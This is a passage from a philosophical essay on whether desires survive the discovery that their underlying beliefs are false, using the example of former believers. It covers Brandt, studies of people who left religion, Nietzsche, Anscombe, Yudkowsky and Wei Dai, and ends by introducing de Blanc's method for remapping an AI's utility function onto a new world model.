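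## Does learning the truth extinguish the desire?

Decision theory allows a believer to keep the same utility function after she stops believing in souls. Whether people do this is a question for psychology. Hume thought that a passion yields as soon as we see that the supposition behind it is false. The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that allows for slower change. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, and irrational otherwise.

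Brandt named this exposure "cognitive psychotherapy", though it needs no therapist. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as she can, at times when it could affect what she wants. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, lists the influences that Brandt rules out: anybody's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. Any of these could bring in somebody else's values, and Brandt wanted only facts and logic to affect the outcome. The test applies even if nobody goes through the process. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, takes an example from the book in which a Harvard professor is deciding whether to accept a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask himself which job he *would* prefer after cognitive psychotherapy.

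### How facts are supposed to remove a desire

Facts about means affect instrumental desires, but Brandt was interested in intrinsic desires, which are roughly final goals. He defined a desire for something as intrinsic if it would persist when the person ignored the thing's likely consequences and everything else that isn't part of the concept of it.

Brandt used the theory of conditioning to explain how facts could affect such a desire. People come to like what they have experienced or imagined alongside something pleasant, and to dislike what they associate with something unpleasant. Suppose a girl hears that mushrooms killed her uncle. For years she thinks of his death whenever she sees one, and by adulthood mushrooms disgust her even when she isn't thinking about him. Then she learns that he died of typhoid. The news alone may not change how she feels. But if she keeps picturing a plate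 of mushrooms while reminding herself that they never hurt anyone in her family, the disgust should fade, because the thought of mushrooms no longer brings anything unpleasant with it.

The wish for souls to reach heaven looks like a good candidate for this treatment. A believer may have learned it as a child from a picture of a garden where her dead relatives were waiting for her. On Brandt's theory, if she often reminded herself that nobody was waiting, the picture would lose its appeal and the wish would weaken. She would have to do this without pressure from others, so a priest who told her that doubt was wicked would spoil the test, as would an atheist who sneered at her.

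As Rosati (1995) notes, Brandt requires only that the person use the information available to her. Nobody has a proof that there are no souls, so the believer would have to consider evidence such as what brain injuries do to memory and character. The wish might have passed the test in 1200 but fail it now. Rosati regards a move to full information as a natural development of Brandt's position. The test would then include the fact that there are no souls, if it is a fact, even if nobody could discover it.

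Brandt also admitted that some people learn a desire so early and so firmly that no amount of exposure to the facts would shift it, and that such a desire is rational by his definition. Suppose one woman learned to care about souls in early childhood and another joined the same church at 35. They accept the same creed and later consider the same evidence against it. If this would make only the convert's desire fade, Brandt's definition counts her desire as irrational but not the other woman's.

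Sennett thinks this result counts heavily against the test. The test also counts an alcoholic's drinking as rational even if he has lost his family and his job and knows exactly why. Sennett suggests a threefold division instead, in which a desire is irrational if the facts would alter it, rational if they would create or strengthen it, and otherwise neither. This seems better for the woman who learned her religion in infancy, because it doesn't count her wish as rational just because the facts wouldn't change it.

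The example also illustrates a wider complaint by Loeb (1995), who argues that theories like Brandt's are attractive because they seem to satisfy two intuitions about a person's good, one about motivation and one about knowledge, but that no single theory can satisfy both. The wish the woman has had since infancy would still motivate her after she had considered all the evidence, but her knowledge played no part in sustaining it.

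Even when a desire fades after someone learns the truth, the truth may not be the cause. Sennett points out that drugs, conditioning and psychoanalysis can also change what people want. A behaviourist could cite the success of conditioning as proof that desires are just conditioned responses, and would be as justified as Brandt is in claiming that desires respond to facts. Sennett also doubts that the effect of the facts can be separated from that of the rest of the treatment. Therapies that confront patients with information often relax them first, and Brandt himself kept repetition and vividness, which seem unnecessary for getting someone to accept a fact.

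Suppose the believer thinks about brain scans every evening for a year and loses interest in heaven. She may have become bored with the subject. Vividly imagining heaven as a dull place for a year might have had the same effect, although that picture is no more accurate than the garden. To show that the truth caused the change, Brandt would need evidence that her wish fades when she accepts the information and not when she merely dwells on it.

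### The same facts in different words

Velleman's main objection is that facts affect our desires only as we represent them, and different representations of the same facts can affect our desires differently. Brandt asks for an ideally vivid representation, but a fact may have several vivid representations that lead to different desires. So there is no single answer to what a person would want after exposure to the facts, because it depends on how they are represented.

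Experiments on wording support the psychological part of this objection. Geurts, in *Goodness*, describes a 1987 study in which the psychologist Irwin Levin asked people to evaluate a purchase of ground beef. People told that the beef was 75% lean rated its quality and taste higher than people told that it was 25% fat. In a follow-up, the difference shrank but did not disappear after people had tasted the beef. This is awkward for Brandt, because eating something presents the facts about as vividly as possible.

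Brandt could reply that the shopper should consider both descriptions. This is a reasonable answer for beef, since subtracting 25 from 100 shows that the descriptions are equivalent. Once she notices this, she can ask whether it makes sense to prefer one packet to the other. She would still have to decide in what order to consider the descriptions and for how long, but perhaps that wouldn't matter much.

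This answer is harder to give when the correction changes the concepts in which the person states her goal. Someone who values warmth can imagine a room on a winter night in the old terms, as people thawing their hands in front of a fire, or as a great many molecules moving quickly. Both descriptions are accurate and can be vivid, but she will probably love the first scene and feel nothing about the second. If the test uses the molecules, it may count against her love of warmth only because molecules are dull. If it uses the fire, her love of warmth will pass the test, but perhaps only because the scene has kept its old associations.

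Hume's example of the longing for a fruit raises no such problem, because the person learns from one bite how the fruit tastes, which is what matters to him. The facts about heat, by contrast, are stated in terms that played no part in the original desire. The shopper can simply check that the two descriptions are equivalent, but the warmth lover has to learn physics first, and philosophers still disagree about when a scientific description captures everything that an everyday one does.

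Souls present a further difficulty, because the relevant fact is that they don't exist, and nonexistence is hard to picture. A believer who tries may imagine an empty heaven, which is still a heaven. She may think about how nothing is left of her grandmother, and long for heaven more than ever. Or she may think about all the people who are not burning in hell, feel relieved, and drop the subject. A defender of Brandt could say that these are different facts and that she should consider them all. But the facts don't determine how much attention she should give to each.

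Brandt's definition of an intrinsic desire creates a further problem, because applying it requires a person to ignore whatever isn't part of the concept of the thing she wants. Being a fluid may have been part of her concept of heat before the correction, but it isn't afterwards. If she applies the definition both before and after, she may not be examining the same desire.

The objection doesn't make Brandt's test useless. A desire clearly fails the test if it would vanish however the person represented the facts. If it would survive every accurate representation, learning more is unlikely to extinguish it. But the test gives no definite answer when a desire would survive some accurate representations and not others, and goals framed in a mistaken ontology are especially likely to be like this.

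### What people keep when they leave a religion

Suppose three women spend their twenties as missionaries and later stop believing in souls. Agnes no longer minds whether anyone dies unbaptised and is puzzled that she ever did. Martha is sure there is nothing to save people from, but when a friend is dying she still badly wants him to repent, and once or twice she has caught herself urging him to. Joan works in a hospice and now feels about people dying alone the way she used to feel about them dying unsaved.

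Agnes has lost her desire. Martha has kept hers, although she no longer holds the belief that supported it, and it still sometimes moves her to act. In Joan, a related desire has replaced the old one. An observer could easily mistake Agnes for Joan, since Agnes might volunteer at the same hospice just because she has always liked looking after the sick. To tell them apart, the observer would have to know whether the wish to comfort the dying was there from the start or grew as the wish to save them faded.

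Psychologists have studied what people keep when they leave a religion, though mostly by asking about their general values and behaviour. The largest body of work is by Daryl Van Tongeren of Hope College and his collaborators, who call these people "religious dones". Their paper *Religious residue* (2021) compared religious dones with people who are religious now and people who never were.

The first study in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020) surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21% of whom said they used to be religious. In all three places, religious people scored highest, formerly religious people next, and people who had never been religious lowest on religiosity, on how helpful they considered themselves, and on wanting everyone in a group to do well.

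The second study used 1,626 people from the same places, in three groups of about equal size. The researchers let them donate part of their payment to Save the Children and spend 5 to 15 extra minutes on another survey. Religious people donated more than leavers, and leavers donated more than people who had never been religious. Among those who agreed to do the extra survey, religious people offered more minutes than either of the other groups, and leavers didn't stand out from the never religious.

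Both studies began by asking people about their religion, and Young worries that this may have reminded believers and former believers that they were supposed to be generous. Van Tongeren thinks this unlikely, because the participants answered many other questions too.

That worry doesn't apply to the third study, which used yearly surveys of 31,604 people in New Zealand between 2009 and 2017. In any given year, a person was much more likely to leave religion and keep volunteering than to leave and stop. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most habits last from one year to the next. If 80% of volunteers carried on each year regardless of what happened to their faith, a volunteer who left religion would still be four times as likely to carry on as to stop. The useful comparison is between volunteers who lost their faith and those who kept it.

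Another project followed the same young people for 10 or 11 years, from adolescence until their mid-to-late twenties. The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values* reports that those who left religion came between the consistently religious and the consistently nonreligious in valuing security, conformity and tradition. In valuing benevolence, there was no statistically significant difference between the leavers and the consistently nonreligious. A missionary's concern for other people's souls probably has more to do with benevolence than with conformity, so the study offers the least support for a religious residue in the value that matters most here.

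Some results point the other way. *Religious Pro-Sociality* describes economic games in which 766 Spaniards divided money or decided whether to trust one another. Nonreligious people gave away less than religious people did, but two groups among the nonreligious did not differ in their social preferences. The researchers took the lack of difference as evidence against the theory that parents pass their values on to their children, and suggested that recent events in people's lives may matter more than early education. Only 30% of the sample was nonreligious, so the study could easily have missed a small difference between the two groups.

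*Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) reports on eight samples from three countries, with a total of 11,017 people. Leavers were more liberal than religious people and, in a pooled analysis of the six samples from the first set of studies, also more liberal than people who had never been religious. Leavers therefore don't always end up between the other two groups. Some may react against what they left. A former missionary, for example, could come to want missionaries kept out of schools, replacing her old aim with one opposed to it.

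### Why these averages say little about salvation

Kind people volunteer and give to Save the Children whatever they think about souls, so Agnes, Martha and Joan might all give the same amount. A study of the aim itself would examine behaviour that makes little sense without it, such as paying for masses for the dead or worrying that a brother's children are growing up unbaptised. Even baptism is an imperfect sign, since many parents have their children baptised to please a grandmother.

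An average can also hide differences between individuals. Suppose that on some measure of religious concern, believers score 8 on average, people who were never religious score 4, and leavers score 6. Every leaver may have dropped from 8 to 6, or half may have dropped to 4 while the other half stayed at 8. Brandt's theory would fare very differently in these two cases.

Selection could produce the same pattern without anyone's concern changing. Suppose committed believers score 8 on the concern, half-hearted believers score 6, and only the half-hearted leave. The leavers will then score lower than the remaining believers, but they already did when they went to church. Studies that follow people over time can check for this if they measure the concern before faith begins to weaken.

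The most serious problem is that people can leave a religion and still believe what it teaches. John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* mentions a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of Americans with no religious affiliation were fairly or absolutely certain that God exists. If they still want to please God, that is unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether the desire would survive losing the belief.

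*To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) measured remaining belief directly in a preregistered study of 925 people, meaning that the researchers had published their plan in advance. People who had left religion were more inclined to believe in hell and the devil than people who had never been religious. Some still partly held these beliefs even though they no longer believed in God. A woman like that may still want her neighbours to escape damnation because she partly expects it, so her desire would rest on her remaining belief in hell.

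Leaving a church is also a very impure form of cognitive psychotherapy, because people who leave may lose friends, quarrel with their parents and find new company that thinks better of them for having left. Brandt excluded rewards, punishments and prestige to rule out such influences. So if leavers stopped caring about salvation, the facts about souls might not be the cause. If they went on caring, it might be because they had never considered those facts in the way Brandt required.

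The research gives some support to the idea that habits of concern outlast religious membership. Van Tongeren and his collaborators attribute this to religious attitudes becoming part of how people see themselves, which changes slowly. If so, a desire that began with a belief may later rest on the person's identity instead. A man who has thought of himself for twenty years as someone who looks after other people may go on doing so without any theory about their souls.

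### Emotions that outlast the belief

People who are afraid of flying often know that it is safer than driving. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, in *The Significance of Recalcitrant Emotion* (2003), call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists despite a conflicting judgment. This is a problem for philosophers who hold that fear involves judging that one is in danger, because they have to say that the fearful passenger judges the plane to be both dangerous and safe. Some instead make the weaker claim that she has the thought of danger without believing it. D'Arms and Jacobson reply that fear is a natural kind of response, with its own typical causes and effects, and is partly independent of our considered judgments. If so, we should expect fear to conflict with those judgments now and then.

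Fear of hell might work in the same way. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* reports on interviews with young people who had left the Church. One said that the idea of going to hell for leaving had stuck with them and was terrifying. Several others also described a fear of punishment, mainly at the beginning. But people who have only just begun to leave may still half believe in hell, as many of those in *To Hell With the Devil* did, in which case their fear doesn't conflict with their judgment. Better evidence would be terror that continued for years in someone who showed no other sign of belief and, for example, was untroubled by breaking the Church's rules.

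D'Arms and Jacobson also distinguish natural emotions, such as fear and anger, from what they call cognitive sharpenings, which are instances of an emotion that we pick out by the thought that accompanies them. Fear of hell, for example, is fear accompanied by the thought of hell. A man who stopped thinking about hell long ago may still wake at night with the same dread, but it is no longer fear of hell, and he may come to feel it about his health or his mortgage.

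The desire to save souls seems to be sharpened in a similar way. When a missionary saw a dying man, she felt pity, and the thought of his soul directed that pity toward saving him. She can pity him without that thought, so her pity alone doesn't show that she still wants him in heaven. Martha is unusual because the old thought comes back with the pity, as the thought of a crash comes back to the passenger whenever the plane shakes.

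The comparison has limits, because recalcitrant emotions explain lapses like Martha's much better than they explain a long project. Fear works quickly, and it is usually useful that it doesn't wait for our considered opinion. A missionary's aim takes years and involves learning a language and raising money. An emotion might make her, against her better judgment, urge a dying friend to repent. But it is hard to see how it could sustain her through five years in a distant country if she was sure throughout that nothing could be done for anyone's soul.

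### Can Christian morals survive Christian belief?

Nietzsche thought that the English had kept the morality of a religion they no longer believed. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), he took the novelist George Eliot as his example. She had lost her evangelical faith as a young woman and translated two influential German critics of Christianity, but she remained very serious about duty. Nietzsche objected that Christianity is a system whose morality consists of God's commands, so anyone who gives up the belief in God also loses the right to the morality. He wrote that the English think they know good and evil by intuition only because Christianity ruled them for so long that they have forgotten where their intuitions came from.

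Nietzsche's complaint is about justification. He mocked the English for keeping their morals as their faith faded, and he didn't predict that the morals would fade too, at least not soon. He and the psychologists therefore agree that people's values can outlast their religion. If his complaint was right, Eliot resembled Martha, except that Martha knows her desire has lost its support.

Eliot had already given a different account of herself in an 1857 essay on the poet Edward Young, who thought that virtue would be foolish without an afterlife. She imagined someone replying that he was honest because he knew how injustice hurts and felt for others who might suffer it. She added that, for some people, moral feeling may come more from the thought that we live briefly and then vanish than from the hope of living forever. On this account, her kindness had never rested on Christian doctrine, even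 if churches had helped teach it to her. Nietzsche's history could be correct and still not count against her, because a belief can cause a value without supporting it.

Fellow feeling is a less convincing source for her belief in absolute duty. F. W. H. Myers, a Cambridge classicist, recalled her telling him that God was inconceivable and immortality unbelievable, but duty was "peremptory and absolute". Sympathy comes and goes, and it is usually stronger for people we can see, so it doesn't seem able to produce a duty that binds everyone, whatever they feel.

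Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher and a Catholic, attacked this idea of duty in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She argued that the special moral sense of "ought" comes from a conception of ethics as law, which requires a lawgiver. Most people in Protestant countries and many philosophers had given up the idea of a divine lawgiver but kept the word and the feeling that it was binding. She compared this to the notion of a criminal surviving after people had abolished and forgotten criminal law and courts. Nietzsche thought that unbelievers had no right to their moral judgments, while Anscombe thought that judgments using this "ought" no longer had a clear sense.

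Her remedy was to stop using the word that way, if psychologically possible, and to call actions "unjust" or "untruthful" instead. She included that condition, so she didn't expect the feeling to disappear merely because an argument had exposed it. One can also reply that words acquire new uses. When an atheist says that nobody ought to torture, she may mean that no one could justify torture to the person who suffers it, which makes sense without a lawgiver. In that case, a similar notion replaced the old notion of duty under the same name when people stopped believing in God.

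Some Christian concerns are easy to restate in this way. Cheating harms customers whether or not God forbids it, so someone who stops believing in God can still object to it for that reason. A missionary who wanted her neighbour saved can't restate her concern so easily after losing her faith. She can say she wants him to be happy, or to be good, or not to be alone when he dies, but a believer can want all of those things for him and still fear for his soul.

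## Should the goal pass to the nearest real thing?

If a missionary who has lost her faith has any choice about her wish to save souls, she could try to let it go or look for something real to care about in its place. In the Arbital article about people who value warmth, Yudkowsky proposes a general rule for such cases, which he calls "rescuing the utility function". The name plays on an old rule in astronomy, saving the phenomena. A new theory of the heavens has to account for the sunrises people have always seen, and accepting it shouldn't lead anyone to expect the sun to start moving erratically. Yudkowsky thinks a discovery about what things are made of should disturb our values just as little.

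Yudkowsky proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, we ought to feel about Y as we felt about X, unless other considerations override this. As he states it, the rule covers only things that turn out to have parts. If there are no souls, they don't consist of anything, so the missionary can't apply the rule directly.

### Is "there is no heat" a fact about heat?

Suppose a woman who values warmth hears that heat is the disordered motion of particles. She imagines particles flying about faster and faster, and the thought doesn't appeal to her. She concludes that science has shown heat doesn't exist. She thinks there are only particles, none of which has a temperature, and that the warmth she feels in a bath is an illusion.

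Yudkowsky would reply that she has confused the fact that heat is not one of the basic things in physics with the value judgment that only basic heat would be worth caring about. "There is no such thing as heat" sounds like the fact, but her despair depends on the value judgment, which no experiment supports. Once she states that judgment openly, she can ask whether she accepts it. Yudkowsky thinks it is a strange demand to make of the universe. Physics was never likely to have the same basic parts as our innate picture of the world, so anyone who made this demand would almost certainly be disappointed.

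This diagnosis doesn't fit everyone who says the same words. A philosopher with a strict view of what old terms refer to might say "there is no heat" and mean only that nothing matches what people once meant by the word. He could say this without regret, since rooms can still be warm. "There are no souls" is usually a plain claim about what exists, so a believer who despairs on hearing it hasn't made the warmth lover's mistake.

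Yudkowsky also explains why she feels nothing about the particles. Our emotions respond to our inborn picture of the world, which includes warmth, whereas we have to learn about kinetic energy. He advises her to imagine a sensation of warmth whenever she thinks of fast-moving particles, so that her feelings attach to the new picture too. He says this isn't self-deception, because the motion *is* the heat. She can even see how, since heat flowing is fast particles knocking into slow ones, and melting is fast particles shaking ice apart.

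Nobody needs such an exercise for socks, because we can see that a sock is just woven thread. Happiness is harder, since we can't see how the firing of neurons could amount to it. Yudkowsky admits that when the link is obscure, telling ourselves to feel the old way about the new thing would seem more like fooling ourselves, but he thinks the same argument applies. He is right only if happiness really is the firing of neurons. If it were something else, a woman who trained herself to feel tenderly about neurons would be deceiving herself. We can use the rule to decide how to feel about a true reduction, but not to show that the reduction is true.

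People may also discover that a single feeling was directed at two different things. Suppose they had loved the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chilli peppers as one thing, warmth. If they then learned how different the two are, Yudkowsky would by default count both as valuable kinds of warmth. But he allows that the discovery might give them some other reason to change how they feel, and they might stop caring about peppers, for example.

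### Going back to before the mistake

Suppose the woman had accepted the caloric theory and concluded that the fluid is what makes warm things good. Then she learns that there is no such fluid. She could give up on warmth. She could look for whatever is most like caloric, which Yudkowsky suggests might be electricity. Or she could drop the theory, go back to the love of warmth she had before she heard of it, and attach that love to the motion of particles. Yudkowsky favours this last option, which he calls "rewind and rescue".

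Electricity may well be the nearest real thing to caloric if she judges by her theory, since it passes unseen through solid bodies and people once thought of it as a fluid too. But the static on a comb wouldn't warm her on a cold morning. Which real thing is nearest depends on whether she starts from the theory or from the feeling she had before it.

Yudkowsky's serious example is divine command theory, which holds that an act is right if and only if God wants it. A believer who decides there is no God could lament that nothing will ever fill the gap, or she could look for the closest thing to a God and obey that. She could also go back to the feelings about kindness and cruelty she had before she tied them to God's wishes, and ask what they respond to in a world without him. Yudkowsky doesn't say what the closest thing to a God would be. The believer might choose a powerful king if she thought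 power entitled God to command, or a wise grandmother if she thought wisdom did.

He prefers rewinding partly because it requires less change. A theory about God's wishes has to change a great deal to work without God, whereas horror at cruelty can continue almost as before. He also thinks we can treat what she concluded from a false belief as a mistake that she needn't preserve. But he concedes that all three courses are consistent, in that someone fully settled into one wouldn't want to switch to another. He claims only that an undecided person would probably find rewinding the most appealing.

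Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with the sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that whatever she commands is right. If they begin to doubt that she knows everything, they have no earlier feeling to return to. They might settle for a queen who knows a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible, though he thinks they would more likely ask the queen what to do. Humans are in the same position with warmth itself, because although we can retrace our reasoning about it, we didn't reason our way into liking it.

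Other people don't need to rewind. Yudkowsky's Alice believes in private property, and no obvious factual error led her to this view. Then she worries about whether anyone can own atoms, since her body keeps exchanging them with the air. She can keep her theory by answering that people can own atoms.

If there are no souls, the missionary made a factual error, but she may struggle to find the feeling that came before it. She may find several. Pity for the dying could lead her to become a nurse, nothing would satisfy a longing to see her grandmother again, and she might be glad to lose a fear of punishment. Or she may find no earlier feeling, because she learned to care about people and their souls in the same lessons. Clare, who wants to serve God for its own sake, may be like this too. Rewinding works best when the false theory was about something the person already cared about, as the caloric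 theory was about warmth.

### Wanting what one would want with better information

Yudkowsky's case for rewinding appeals to extrapolated volition, which is roughly what someone would want if she knew more, had considered more arguments and understood herself better. He had proposed it as an objective for artificial intelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a friend who asks you to fetch him orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade, and you bring it because you think he would have wanted it if he had known what was there. Similarly, the woman who came to value caloric wouldn't have done so if she had known what heat was.

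The lemonade is a good choice only if the friend was thirsty. If he was baking an orange cake, he would rather you went to the shop. With better information he would know what is available, but what he will accept instead depends on why he wanted the juice. Someone who wants a thing for its own sake may accept no substitute, however much she knows.

Yudkowsky also suggests imagining that you had always known the truth and that nobody had ever told you to be upset about it. A child who grew up knowing that heat is molecular motion would probably still love warm rooms. This works because people like warmth whatever theory they learn. It helps Clare much less. If she had grown up without believing in God, she might have become a passionate sailor, but that gives her little reason to take up sailing at fifty. Having always known the truth could have left her with very different desires from those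 she would have if she learned it now.

Extrapolated volition also offers the former believer in divine commands a new account of rightness, which Arbital explains by comparison with counting. There can be six apples on a table without any of them being labelled "six". Someone can miscount them, and a pill that made him think there were seven wouldn't add an apple. On this account, "right" stands for the output of a fixed but very complicated function, which starts from what we value now and allows for arguments that would change our minds. So we can likewise be wrong about what is right, and a pill that made murder seem fine wouldn't make it so.

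This preserves much of what the believer thought about rightness, but not the common idea that a valid moral argument should persuade anyone who isn't making a mistake. A machine that wanted only paper clips could understand every moral argument and go on making paper clips. If a valid argument had to persuade this machine, no moral argument would be valid. Arbital therefore gives up that idea to rescue the others.

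Yudkowsky leaves open how many of a person's explicit moral theories to keep, and gives arguments on several sides without endorsing any. One could keep every theory that doesn't need an enormous stretch, be wary of any that rest on fragile reasoning, or keep none and start again from the feelings. One argument for starting again is that people are bad at constructing moral theories, and that most of the ones they hold are incoherent, evil or both. An argument against it is that some of our best principles may have factual errors in their history. For example, Christian theology helped people to develop explicit opposition to slavery, and many may have come to believe in equal rights because they thought God had created all souls equal. Starting again could discard their belief in equality along with their belief in souls.

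Yudkowsky also considers the argument that the choice of rule should depend on what each one would produce. Starting from feelings alone might lead to a selfish and angry outlook, while preserving the theories might lead to a muddle of claims about who is going to hell. If a superintelligent machine could work out the results, one person might review them and reject any rule that led to something horrifying. But Yudkowsky points out that ancient Greeks reviewing the results might have recoiled at how little we think of a glorious death in battle.

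Someone who learned from a sermon about souls that slavery is wrong may now think so because of what it does to slaves. She can then stop believing in souls and still think slavery is wrong. If she has no other reason, losing her belief in souls is more likely to make her give up the principle too.

### Why consistency doesn't decide

Physics and logic don't determine whether an undecided person should erase her feelings about warmth or attach them to molecular motion, since she could be consistent either way. Yudkowsky accepts this in the Arbital article. He addresses someone who is still confused and hasn't settled on any principles, and he hopes that keeping her feelings about warmth will look better to her. His main appeal is that becoming an agent whose utility function is zero everywhere wouldn't be very sensible.

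But a woman who stops caring about warmth can still care about her friends and her garden. Her utility function becomes zero everywhere only if she drops warmth *because* it isn't basic, and then drops everything else for the same reason. Yudkowsky's appeal is therefore a good argument against the principle that only basic things matter, but not against simply ceasing to care about warmth, or about souls.

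A person has to decide this by something she already values, which will often be the feeling in question. People can't delete an emotion by resolving to, so a woman who has half persuaded herself that warmth is worthless will still enjoy the fire. Yudkowsky thinks this may be lucky, because she can still change her mind. But people may also decide by a wish to be rid of a feeling. A man who grew up terrified of hell may want above all to stop caring about it, and that is then a reason for him to give up the concern.

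Moral error theorists, who think all our moral judgments are false, face a similar choice about morality as a whole. Lutz (2014), in *The ‘Now What’ Problem for Error Theory*, describes several answers. Abolitionists would drop moral judgments and talk, as chemists dropped phlogiston. Conservationists would keep believing in daily life that murder is wrong, while believing when they do philosophy that nothing is wrong. Lutz thinks this is irrational and prefers substitution, keeping the moral words but using them for something real, such as the speaker's own disapproval.

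Lutz can't claim that error theorists are morally obliged to do this. He argues instead from goals he thinks almost everyone has, such as holding only true beliefs and getting along with friends. Zhao (2022) replies in *The Goal Problem in the "Now What" Problem* that normal people have different goals. George is so honest that he would rather give up moral words than use them in a private sense, so he has reason to abolish morality. Peter believes in values because they help him find his way among other people, and he has reason to conserve morality because he would rather keep that belief than follow the arguments against it. Former believers may differ in the same way, and there may be no single thing they should all do with an old religious goal.

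It can also be unclear whether a substitute preserves anything. Jaquet (2020), in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem*, argues that replacing moral judgments with attitudes, or with beliefs about non-moral facts, is no real alternative to abolishing them, because there is nothing moral about the replacements. One could say the same of Joan, the former missionary who now feels about people dying alone as she used to feel about them dying unsaved. Holding a dying man's hand has nothing to do with salvation, so perhaps she lost one goal and acquired another. Her feeling carried over, which is a reason to call the goal redirected, but she now wants something different for him.

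### Dropping values one at a time

Wei Dai, who thought up the coin-collecting robot, worries that people drop values too readily when their picture of the world changes. Many people would refuse to enter a teleporter that scanned and destroyed them and built a copy elsewhere, because they value physical continuity with their future selves. In *Beware Selective Nihilism* (2012), Dai reads an essay by Yudkowsky on personal identity as arguing that it would be crazy to keep valuing this continuity once we know that it doesn't exist in fundamental physics. But pain and happiness don't exist at that level either. We can't define them in terms of particles, and we disagree about strange cases, yet we don't conclude that they are worthless.

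This looks awkward for Yudkowsky because it closely resembles his own argument about warmth. He replied under the post that he hadn't dropped the value. He said he still cared about continuity, but now looked for it in patterns or causal connections, because the idea that particles keep their identity over time had turned out to be nonsense. On his account, he had rescued the value. Dai answered that we probably value several kinds of continuity. If so, someone who moves all her concern to one kind may lose another without noticing.

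Another commenter, Tyrrell McAllister, objected that what matters is whether a thing reduces to physics, not whether it is basic in physics. Pain may reduce to something physical, while some talk of physical continuity makes no sense in quantum mechanics, so one could consistently keep pain and discard that kind of continuity. McAllister's distinction is right, and it also explains why warmth and souls need different treatment. But Dai had a good answer about the teleporter. Even if continuity can't consist in particles keeping their identity, it might consist in something else, which he thought Yudkowsky hadn't ruled out.

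A third commenter doubted that we originally valued physical continuity, and suggested that a false idea of physics had made it seem important. If so, Yudkowsky's method would have us rewind past that idea. People may not be able to tell by introspection whether a value came before a theory or grew out of it, so rewinding may be harder to apply than the caloric example suggests.

Dai advises keeping all our apparent values until we better understand how to handle such crises, because we may be unable to recover one that we discard by mistake. Yudkowsky's own example supports Dai, since a woman who had erased her love of warmth would not want it back. Keeping an inert goal does little harm, but a former missionary who still has a few doubts about her unbelief might keep donating to missions when the money could have paid for a hospital bed.

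### Might there be no good translation?

Dai has also suggested that the search for a new object could fail altogether. Our everyday picture of the world treats people as basic things, each labeled with an amount of pain and one labeled "self". Our values seem to apply to that picture, but physics has no such labels, so we would need to translate the values into physical terms. Evolution put the everyday picture together from rough shortcuts, so there may be many possible translations and no principled way to choose among them. Many people can't accept arbitrariness in morality, and Dai thinks their feelings of nihilism could be legitimate if every translation is arbitrary. He is far from certain that nihilism is correct, and wants only to keep it as a possibility.

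The teleporter shows why an arbitrary choice of translation might matter. If "person" has no exact physical meaning, there may be no single answer to what the traveller will see after stepping in. Her wish to survive could be translated so that stepping in is acceptable or so that it is suicide, and it would be disturbing to decide between the two by tossing a coin.

Such cases don't make the ordinary ones arbitrary. Any translation worth considering will count a man with a broken leg as being in pain, even if translations differ on whether a snail is. Avoiding arbitrariness is only one of the things a person values, and it would be odd to value it so much that she stopped caring about everyone's pain because she couldn't decide about the snail's. Dai observes that people cope in practice by keeping the everyday picture and adding a little physics where it helps, but he doubts that this would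 still work if people could be copied or merged.

Dai considers the loss of faith comparatively mild, but it may not be for someone who cared most about pleasing God. She may never have had to weigh her other concerns against each other, because God's wishes always decided between them, and now she has no other way to choose.

Still, Dai's point that most of the old picture survives helps explain why rewinding is possible after a loss of faith. The former believer still lives among people who suffer and die, so whatever she felt for them before she learned any theology is still directed at something real. Dai's robot has no earlier feeling about coins to go back to. It can't apply even the simple rule of valuing a thing's parts as it valued the thing until somebody tells it which arrangements of particles are coins.

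## Can the transfer of a goal to a new ontology be computed?

A programmer could tell Dai's robot which arrangements of particles are coins, but she would have to understand its new model. A model that a machine learned from experience may be in a form nobody can read. De Blanc proposed that the machine could itself work out how its old model corresponds to its new one by comparing how the two behave.

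### De Blanc's method

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model enters a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's possible actions and observations stay the same when it changes models, because the change does not affect its hardware, such as its wheels and camera.

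The agent's utility function, U, covers only the states of the old model, O₀. To score a state of the new model, O₁, the agent uses a map, φ, from new states to old ones. A new state may have no exact counterpart, so φ can assign probabilities to several old states, such as 70% to one and 30% to another. The new utility function, U∘φ, averages U over the old states, weighted by these probabilities. If the two old states in this example score 10 and 0, the new state scores 7.

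To find φ, the agent also needs a map from the old model to the new one, which de Blanc calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. With good maps, the agent can use either model to approximate the other. To predict what action x does in the new model, it could translate the present state into the old model with φ, predict the next state there, and translate that state back with φ⁻¹. This prediction, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to the new model's prediction, T₁ˣ. The same should hold with the models swapped. The observations should match too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

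A computer then searches for the pair of maps that makes the total mismatch as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The printed formula multiplies each observation matrix by both maps, which the sizes of the matrices don't generally allow, but de Blanc's prose describes the version above. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over all the states. In the examples below, each model is deterministic, so if the imitation gives the true outcome a probability of p, that adds −log₂ p bits to D. This is zero when p is 1 and one bit when p is one half.

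### A corridor with an extra square

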